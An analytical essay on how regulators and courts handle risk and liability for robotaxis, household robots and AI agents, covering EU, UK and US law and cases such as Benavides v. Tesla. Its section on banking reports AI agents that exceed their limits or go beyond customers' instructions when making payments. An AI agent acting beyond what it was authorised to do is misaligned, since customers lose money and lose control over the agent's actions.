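Overall safety can improve while some people become less safe. Suppose the 100 deaths under human driving are 80 people in vehicles and 20 pedestrians, and automated cars would instead kill 40 people in vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths rise by half. Koopman and Wagner want a credible risk target to account for this kind of shift, along with injuries and the conditions in which the cars actually drive. A regulator can check for it by setting a separate limit for pedestrians, although deaths in small groups are few, so it takes longer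 to tell whether the limit is being met.

Bystanders also never agreed to the risk, whereas passengers choose to take a robotaxi. The German ethics commission that endorsed a positive risk balance also held, in its rule on unavoidable crashes, that those who create mobility risks must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. Lack of consent can't be decisive by itself, since pedestrians haven't agreed to human drivers either. It matters more when the new system increases a bystander's risk and the benefits go to passengers and shareholders.

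In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that good statistics don't excuse careless driving. His main example is the Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. The crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo argued that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. Koopman replies that this compares only how the drivers would react once the child was visible, whereas a careful driver would already have slowed down.

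Both claims can be true. Suppose a child steps out 6 metres ahead of a car travelling at 17 mph. If the car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 6.4 metres to stop, so it hits the child at about 5 mph. A person driving at the same speed who takes a full second to react hits the child before braking at all. But a person driving at 10 mph who also takes a second to react, and brakes equally hard, stops in 5.9 metres and doesn't hit the child.

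Koopman wants companies to compare the vehicle with a careful and competent driver in each crash. Regulators already use a similar idea. Cieslik and colleagues describe how the UN rule on automated lane keeping includes a model of such a driver to separate preventable crashes from others. But almost any crash looks avoidable in hindsight, and a car that always allowed for a child stepping out from behind a parked van would have to pass every van very slowly. Regulators and companies can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand which situations call for extra care.

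The two sides can often both get what they want. Driving 200 metres past a school at 10 mph instead of 17 adds about 18 seconds to a trip, so ALARP would require it even of a fleet with an excellent average. The case for early release is a reason not to withhold the whole service, but it doesn't justify refusing such a minor restriction. The same reasoning favours narrow measures around school buses over the full halt that the Austin school district requested. The conflict is harder to resolve when there is no easy remedy, for example if nobody knew how to reduce the extra pedestrian deaths. A lower total then doesn't settle whether the region may accept those deaths.

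### Releasing under uncertainty: positive trust balance

A company can't be sure of meeting any of these tests before its vehicles are in large-scale use. Koopman and Wagner illustrate this with a campaign of 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded driving and 10 million miles of road tests. If there are 100 kinds of dangerous event, each occurring on average once in 100 million miles, about 37 of them would be missing from the recordings. In service, one of those 37 would occur about every 2.7 million miles.

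Their proposal, positive trust balance, permits release when the best estimate of risk is acceptable but the uncertainty is still large. The company must meet four conditions:

1. It has done as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable.
2. It has followed established engineering practice, including existing standards for ordinary software.
3. It monitors operation through safety performance indicators, investigates near misses and corrects their causes.
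4. It has a strong and open safety culture, so that the first three conditions hold when they are expensive.

A company fails if its own best estimate is that the system is too dangerous, if it sets a low standard at release because it expects updates to fix the bugs later, or if it waits for several fatal crashes before it acts. Good practice for machine learning is still developing, but Koopman and Wagner do not accept this as an excuse to skip well-known practice elsewhere. Training a model on its test data is also bad practice, since the test then proves very little.

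The proposal's main weakness is that outsiders can't easily check a company's culture or promises, while the public bears the risk if the promises are false. A regulator could make the promises more concrete by attaching thresholds to a permit. For example, a company might have to stop driving near schools after a set number of violations and show an outside assessor that it had fixed the problem before it resumed.

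The approach also relies on near misses being much more common than serious harm, so that the company can learn from them before people get hurt. This suits a refund agent, because the company can learn from each wrong payment that an employee rejects, with little harm done. It suits a household robot less well, since most near misses happen in private homes and the maker never hears about them. If the first failure could be catastrophic, feedback may come too late to justify the release.

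### What European law requires before sale

*Article 9* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's amended text, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks in intended use, and evaluate the risks under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Before sale, they must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. The remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

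*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out that Article 9 doesn't define "acceptable", and argues that a risk isn't acceptable merely because it is inevitable. There should also be credible limits on the harm the system can do. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and doesn't mention cost. Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP, although *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the Act through ALARP and proportionality. Article 9 covers unforeseen conditions mainly after sale, when the provider has to evaluate further risks that appear in its monitoring data.

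These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and the monitoring duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. Providers also have little detailed guidance so far. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one finished harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest are still in development.

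The Omnibus removed machinery, including industrial robots, from the direct scope of Article 9. Industrial robots instead come under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. By 2 August 2028, additions to that regulation must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' safeguards unsettled for two years. EUROGIP notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the general health and safety requirements apply fully in the meantime, so the gap is in the AI-specific rules.

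Under the European Union's general requirements, manufacturers must reduce risks in the same order as ISO 12100, with warnings last. They must also consider foreseeable misuse and design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. But most of the detailed requirements cover only hazards that arise in conditions the manufacturer foresaw or in foreseeable abnormal situations. For other hazards, the law relies on the general design principles and on limits that work whatever the cause of the hazard.

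### When a warning moves risk to the user

A warning can fairly leave a risk with the user if the user can understand it, act on it and decline the risk, and if the maker couldn't reasonably have removed the hazard. For example, a manual might prohibit using a warehouse robot on slopes steeper than 5 degrees. A buyer who knows this limit before signing the contract can measure the ramps and choose another machine if they are too steep.

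By contrast, a warning that "the system may not detect all persons" gives a worker almost nothing to act on. Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift with AI emergency braking that fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver gets no explanation, and no record shows what went wrong. A warning in the manual wouldn't have helped the driver brake sooner, and the colleague may never have seen it. Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility should stay with those who design, make and deploy such systems. That seems right for a failure the driver can neither predict nor prevent, though an employer who ignored a clear limit on where to use the forklift would share the responsibility.

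Some instructions are impossible to follow. For example, a supplier might tell a shop to check all 5,000 refunds its AI agent issues each day, which would take about 42 hours of work a day. A manual's instruction that a worker watch a robot for a whole shift fits badly with the Machinery Regulation, whose ergonomic principles include avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

Makers should also account for people who will ignore a warning. Suppose a company sells 10,000 restaurant robots and prohibits using them to carry hot oil. Without the warning, staff would ask each robot to do so once a week. If the warning prevents 90% of these requests, 52,000 a year remain. The company has to include them in the remaining risk or fit a temperature sensor that makes the robot refuse. If its advertisements show the robot carrying a fryer basket, the company also breaks the rule that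 sales literature must not contradict the safety instructions.

A warning does little to reduce the risk from a hazard that the maker could have removed or that users can't avoid. It is mainly evidence that the maker knew about the hazard, which may help an injured person claim compensation.

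## Who pays when an unforeseen condition causes harm

An injured person can usually claim compensation in one of three ways. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether someone took less care than a careful person or company would have, given what they could have foreseen. In a product liability claim, it asks whether the product was defective, however careful the maker was. Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for a machine pays for the harm it causes, even without fault or a defect. Lawyers often call product liability "strict" too, because it does not require fault, but the claimant must still prove a defect.

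### One accident under three rules

Suppose an owner tells a household robot to tidy the living room, then leaves the room. A visitor is sitting on the sofa with her leg, in a plaster cast, on a footstool. The robot mistakes the cast for a cushion and pulls the footstool away. Her leg drops and breaks again, which costs her €60,000 in treatment and lost wages. The maker had tested the robot around seated people, but never around anyone in a cast.

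The visitor would probably lose a negligence claim against the owner if the robot had tidied safely for months. She would have a better chance if it had pulled a chair away from someone the week before. The maker would argue that nobody had thought of a cast, but courts often require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Britain's highest court compensated a boy who was burned when a paraffin lamp exploded at an unattended manhole, because it was foreseeable that the lamp could burn a child, even though the explosion was not. Likewise, it seems foreseeable that a robot would move furniture someone is leaning on.

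The visitor also has to show that reasonable care would have prevented the accident. American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < PL.

Suppose the maker has sold 20,000 robots, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of causing a €60,000 injury in this way. The expected harm is €24,000 a year, or €120,000 over a five-year working life. It would be careless to skip an €80,000 test programme that prevented these injuries, but not one that cost €200,000. If the condition was unforeseen, though, nobody estimated the probability of injury beforehand, so the court has to estimate it with hindsight.

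In a product liability claim, how careful the maker was doesn't matter. People are probably entitled to expect a household robot to leave a footstool alone while someone is using it, so the maker would probably pay. In many American states, someone claiming a design defect must also show that a reasonable alternative design was available, which makes the claim more like one for negligence.

Under strict liability, the owner would pay because the robot was hers, and she could then try to recover the money from the maker. Countries commonly have strict liability rules for particular hazards, such as cars or dogs, but not for household robots. Legislators can extend these rules. *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* (Hausding, 2026) describes a German government bill, due for a vote in July 2026, that would make the keepers of e-scooters liable so that injured people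 could claim compensation more easily.

| Route | What the visitor must establish | Who pays | When she gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the injury | The maker or the owner, if careless | Both took reasonable care |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the injury | The maker | The robot was as safe as people may expect, or nobody could have discovered the defect |
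| Strict liability | That the robot caused the injury | The owner, or whoever the law names | No such law covers household robots |

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, so its developer can be liable even when not at fault. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products, so two identical robots sold a week apart may fall under different laws.

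A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. Tidying a room with a guest in it is a foreseeable use of a household robot, even if nobody foresaw the cast. The maker can't escape liability just by showing that the condition was outside its tests or its stated operating conditions. Courts also consider the instructions, but a limit that users will predictably ignore probably wouldn't help the maker much.

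A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Being able to send updates counts as control. The rule addresses defects like Waymo's August 2025 update, after which its cars drove past stopped school buses, although the directive doesn't apply in Texas. A robot maker that learns of an accident in one home and sends no repair to the others may also be liable for the next accident. However, releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

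The visitor would struggle to find the cause of her accident, since the evidence is in the robot's logs and its trained model. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the maker refuses, if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can try to rebut each presumption. These rules matter for learned models because even the maker may be unable to explain why a model made a particular mistake.

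The maker also owes just as much when a third party contributed to the harm, as the Nissan driver did in the Cruise crash, and it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A maker doesn't have to pay for harm caused by an unforeseen condition if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. It isn't enough that the maker didn't know about the defect or never tested for it. A public catalogue of driving conditions, such as Koopman and Fratrik's, therefore weakens the defence of any carmaker that overlooked an item in it.

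The defence also becomes harder to use over time. Under the 1985 rules, only knowledge available when the product went into circulation counted. Under the new directive, knowledge that becomes available while the maker still controls the product also counts. Suppose a company sells a robot in 2027, researchers publish the problem with plaster casts in 2029, and the visitor is injured in 2030. If the company could still update the robot, its defence would probably fail.

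A court also has to decide how specifically to describe the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that this robot mistakes plaster casts for cushions, but engineers have known for years that trained models make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data. Under that more general description, the defence would almost never succeed for a robot with a learned model. A very specific description would have the opposite effect, because almost every accident is new when described in enough detail. Germany's Federal Court of Justice leaned towards the general description in a 2009 case about airbags that inflated without a crash, considering whether the general risk of the design was discoverable rather than the specific fault. If other courts follow it, the directive will come close to strict liability for learned systems.

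Most EU countries allowed this defence under the 1985 rules, and the new directive lets countries keep their existing exceptions. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence entirely, Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany allows it except for genetic engineering products. A robot maker could therefore use it in Germany but not in Finland. Luxembourg also excluded the defence under the old rules. A country can add new exceptions only for specific product categories, and it must show that they are proportionate and serve the public interest.

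### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many seem likely to be late. In about August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had draft laws and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since completed its law, which parliament passed on 8 October and published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria's justice ministry finished consulting the public on its draft on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

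These delays matter to injured people because a directive binds governments but generally creates no duties for private companies until countries write it into national law. A visitor injured by a new robot in a country that is late in doing so might have to sue under the old rules, although courts there must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can. Claims involving the same robot could therefore be subject to different rules of proof in different countries.

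### Responsibility for driving in the United Kingdom

Britain is outside the directive, though CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland has to implement it. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, responsibility for how a self-driving vehicle drives is assigned before any accident happens. When the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving, a company takes on that responsibility as its "authorised self-driving entity". Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a vehicle commits traffic offences, the regulator can fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

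The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. The user must still be fit to drive, because the vehicle can signal them to take over, and they become responsible again after a transition period. A vehicle with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator to handle tasks such as responding to breakdowns.

An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the maker. The injured person doesn't have to prove a defect in the software. The insurer has more money and expertise to do that, and it sees many similar claims.

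Parliament passed the 2024 Act in May of that year, but the government is bringing it into force in stages. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. On that timetable, ordinary drivers will not get the protection against prosecution until 2027.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

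In the United States, a jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a carmaker. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

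Tesla blamed McGee, who had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. But Tesla had said that Autopilot's steering function was meant for highways and limited-access roads, and he could still use it on a road that ended at a T-junction. The families' lawyers argued that Tesla could have blocked it there. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

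In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's share of losses that the jury put at about $129 million.

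Under the EU directive, a carmaker with a defective product would owe the victims the whole $129 million, because the driver's part in the crash would not reduce its liability to them. The carmaker would then have to recover the driver's share from him, and would bear that loss if he couldn't pay. But European courts rarely award punitive damages like those that make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes.

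The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. That reason is weak by itself, since punitive damages depend on Tesla's conduct, not the driver's. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the whole judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million.

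The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business group, objects that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. This objection is more serious, because a carmaker can't easily know which optional safeguard a later jury will treat as necessary. It is weaker when the maker has already identified the unsafe conditions, as Tesla had, and the car can detect them.

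### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over the system. The term compares that person, usually the nearest human operator, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

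A person is in this position if they lacked the information, time or authority to prevent the harm. McGee fits this description only partly, because he could have prevented the crash by watching the road but couldn't change the design that let him use Autopilot there. The jury assigned him only part of the fault.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian whom its software had detected more than five seconds earlier but had repeatedly misclassified. The safety driver, who was watching a video on her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which had designed the software and assigned a single person to watch it for hours.

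The UK's Automated Vehicles Act would protect a user-in-charge from this kind of blame for as long as the car drives itself. The protection is weakest at the handover, because if the car meets something unfamiliar and gives the user a few seconds' notice, they may become responsible before they understand what is happening. The protection therefore depends on how much notice the regulator requires cars to give.

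The EU directive protects bystanders well, because the maker can't reduce their compensation by blaming an operator's mistake. Owners have less protection, because a court can reduce or refuse their compensation if the robot injures them and they were partly at fault. A maker could use this rule to shift blame to an owner who ignored a vague instruction to "supervise the robot at all times". Courts can prevent that by considering whether the owner could realistically have followed the instruction.

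### Mistaken purchases, payments and deletions by AI agents

Customers of several American banks are now in a similar position. Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo has treated a transaction by an outside AI agent as the customer's own if the customer gave the agent their login details or permission to make transactions. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that the customer is liable even if the agent misinterprets an instruction or exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection law applies. Inteligencia's *AI Agent Liability* (2026) reports similar terms at Citi, PNC and Citizens. Citi customers are also responsible if someone hacks the agent, but they can use the bank's own agents without this added liability.

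The banks' argument is reasonable because they can't tell what a customer told an agent to do. JPMorgan blocks outside agents that log in with customers' credentials. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report, which Reuters couldn't immediately verify, that some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions. But customers can't inspect an agent's model either. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, has said that AI developers should bear responsibility for such accidents.

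American law may not help the customer much. A federal rule, Regulation E, limits customers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, for example to $50 if they report a stolen card within two business days. But the rule generally doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Whether an AI agent counts as such a person is unsettled. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits. California is examining whether the banks are shifting losses unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

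The agent's provider may owe very little. For customers outside Europe, OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, someone who pays $20 a month for an agent that sends $3,000 to the wrong account could recover at most $240 from the provider, and would lose the other $2,760 if the bank refused to help.

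Mistaken purchases are often easier to reverse. A contract made through an agent can bind the customer, but many shops accept returns, and EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days. This right doesn't cover hotel rooms for fixed dates or most passenger transport, which are among the things people most want an agent to book.

The EU directive covers some data deletions but not mistaken payments. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells a defective agent is liable for injuries and for the destruction of private data, even if it was not at fault. If a defect causes an agent to delete a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them. A company can't use the directive to claim for a deleted customer database, and neither a company nor a consumer can use it to claim for a mistaken payment. For these losses, they have to rely on their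 contracts or on national negligence law.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026), Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and doesn't give someone who loses money a general right to compensation.

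Liability is clearer when a business uses an agent to deal with the public. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The shop with the refund agent would likewise be responsible to its customers for the agent's mistakes. If the agent pays the wrong person, the shop bears the loss unless it can recover the money from that person or from the agent's supplier.

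### How insurers treat robots and agents

Insurers can usually treat an injury by a robot like other product or workplace claims, but they have little experience to base premiums on. Suppose a maker's robots have worked 100,000 hours without an injury. By the failure-free formula, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate is about 3 per 100,000 hours. If each robot works 1,000 hours a year and an average claim costs €60,000, the expected cost could be as high as €1,800 per robot each year. If the true rate is one injury per million hours, the expected cost is €60. An insurer that charges €1,800 will make cautious companies pay too much, but one that charges €60 may collect far too little to cover its claims.

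Shared software creates a larger problem for insurers, who rely on most customers not claiming at the same time. If 100,000 customers use agents built on one model, and an update makes each agent lose €2,000 on the same afternoon, the insurers face €200 million in claims at once. Simultaneous requests for help overloaded Waymo's remote assistants in the same way.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Others sell dedicated cover. Since 2025, the startup Armilla has offered policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Reed Smith advises companies in Europe to check whether their existing policies cover the directive's wider liability for software and lost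 data. An agent's operator should also check whether its policy covers payments the agent makes by mistake, since a policy that covers fraud may not cover errors by the operator's own software.

### Makers, operators, users or a common fund

When legislators decide who pays for unforeseen harm, they usually consider who can prevent it, who profits from the system and who can afford the loss.

| Who pays | Ability to prevent harm | Profit | Ability to afford the loss |
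|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Can repair every copy through an update | Earns from every sale | Good for a large company, poor for a startup |
| Operator | Decides where and when the system works | Earns or saves money from its use | Usually good with insurance |
| User | Only through choices the user understands | Gains convenience | Often poor |
| Common fund | Little, unless contributions depend on safety records | None | Good, because many people contribute |

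The case for charging makers is strongest for conditions that nobody has listed. Suppose unlisted hazards in a fleet of robots cause €2 million of harm a year, and a further search costing €300,000 a year would prevent a quarter of it. If ordinary care doesn't require that search, a maker liable only for negligence saves nothing by doing it, while a maker that pays for all the harm saves €500,000 in compensation. Makers can also spread the cost. The visitor's €60,000 would be a severe loss for most households, but it is €3 for each of the 20,000 robots sold.

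Makers can object that they pay for the harm their products cause but get no credit for the harm they prevent. A robotaxi company with 6 serious crashes pays for all 6, even if human drivers would have had 10. But drivers and their insurers would have paid for many of those 10, so the company's bill should still be lower than theirs. The objection is stronger for household robots, since people don't usually pay anyone when they injure themselves doing their own chores. A new maker might also go bankrupt after one large claim, which would leave later victims with nothing. Compulsory insurance would protect those victims if insurers were willing to offer it.

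Operators should bear more of the cost when the harm depends on where or when they used the system. A warehouse that sends a robot up a ramp steeper than the robot's stated limit could have prevented the accident more easily than the maker. It makes less sense to charge users for failures they can't predict, since they can respond only by not using the product.

A common fund can pay people quickly without deciding who was at fault. New Zealand has had one for all kinds of accidents since 1974. It would cover the visitor's injury, but she generally couldn't sue for compensation. A fund is most useful when the responsible company is bankrupt or nobody can identify the cause. The EU directive lets countries set up funds for some of these cases but doesn't require it. If every maker contributes the same amount, though, careless makers pay no more than careful ones. The British arrangement, in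 which an insurer pays first and then pursues whoever was at fault, avoids much of this problem and seems a good model for injuries caused by robots.

The fairest way to divide the cost of an agent's financial mistakes is probably for the customer to pay for losses caused by their own instructions, and for the provider to pay when the agent goes beyond them. This requires a reliable record of what the customer authorised. *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Meta is developing a protocol with the AI company Sierra that would identify a personal agent to a business and obtain the customer's permission. If the protocol also recorded the amount and recipient the customer approved, a bank could see whether a $3,000 transfer was the customer's mistake or the agent's.
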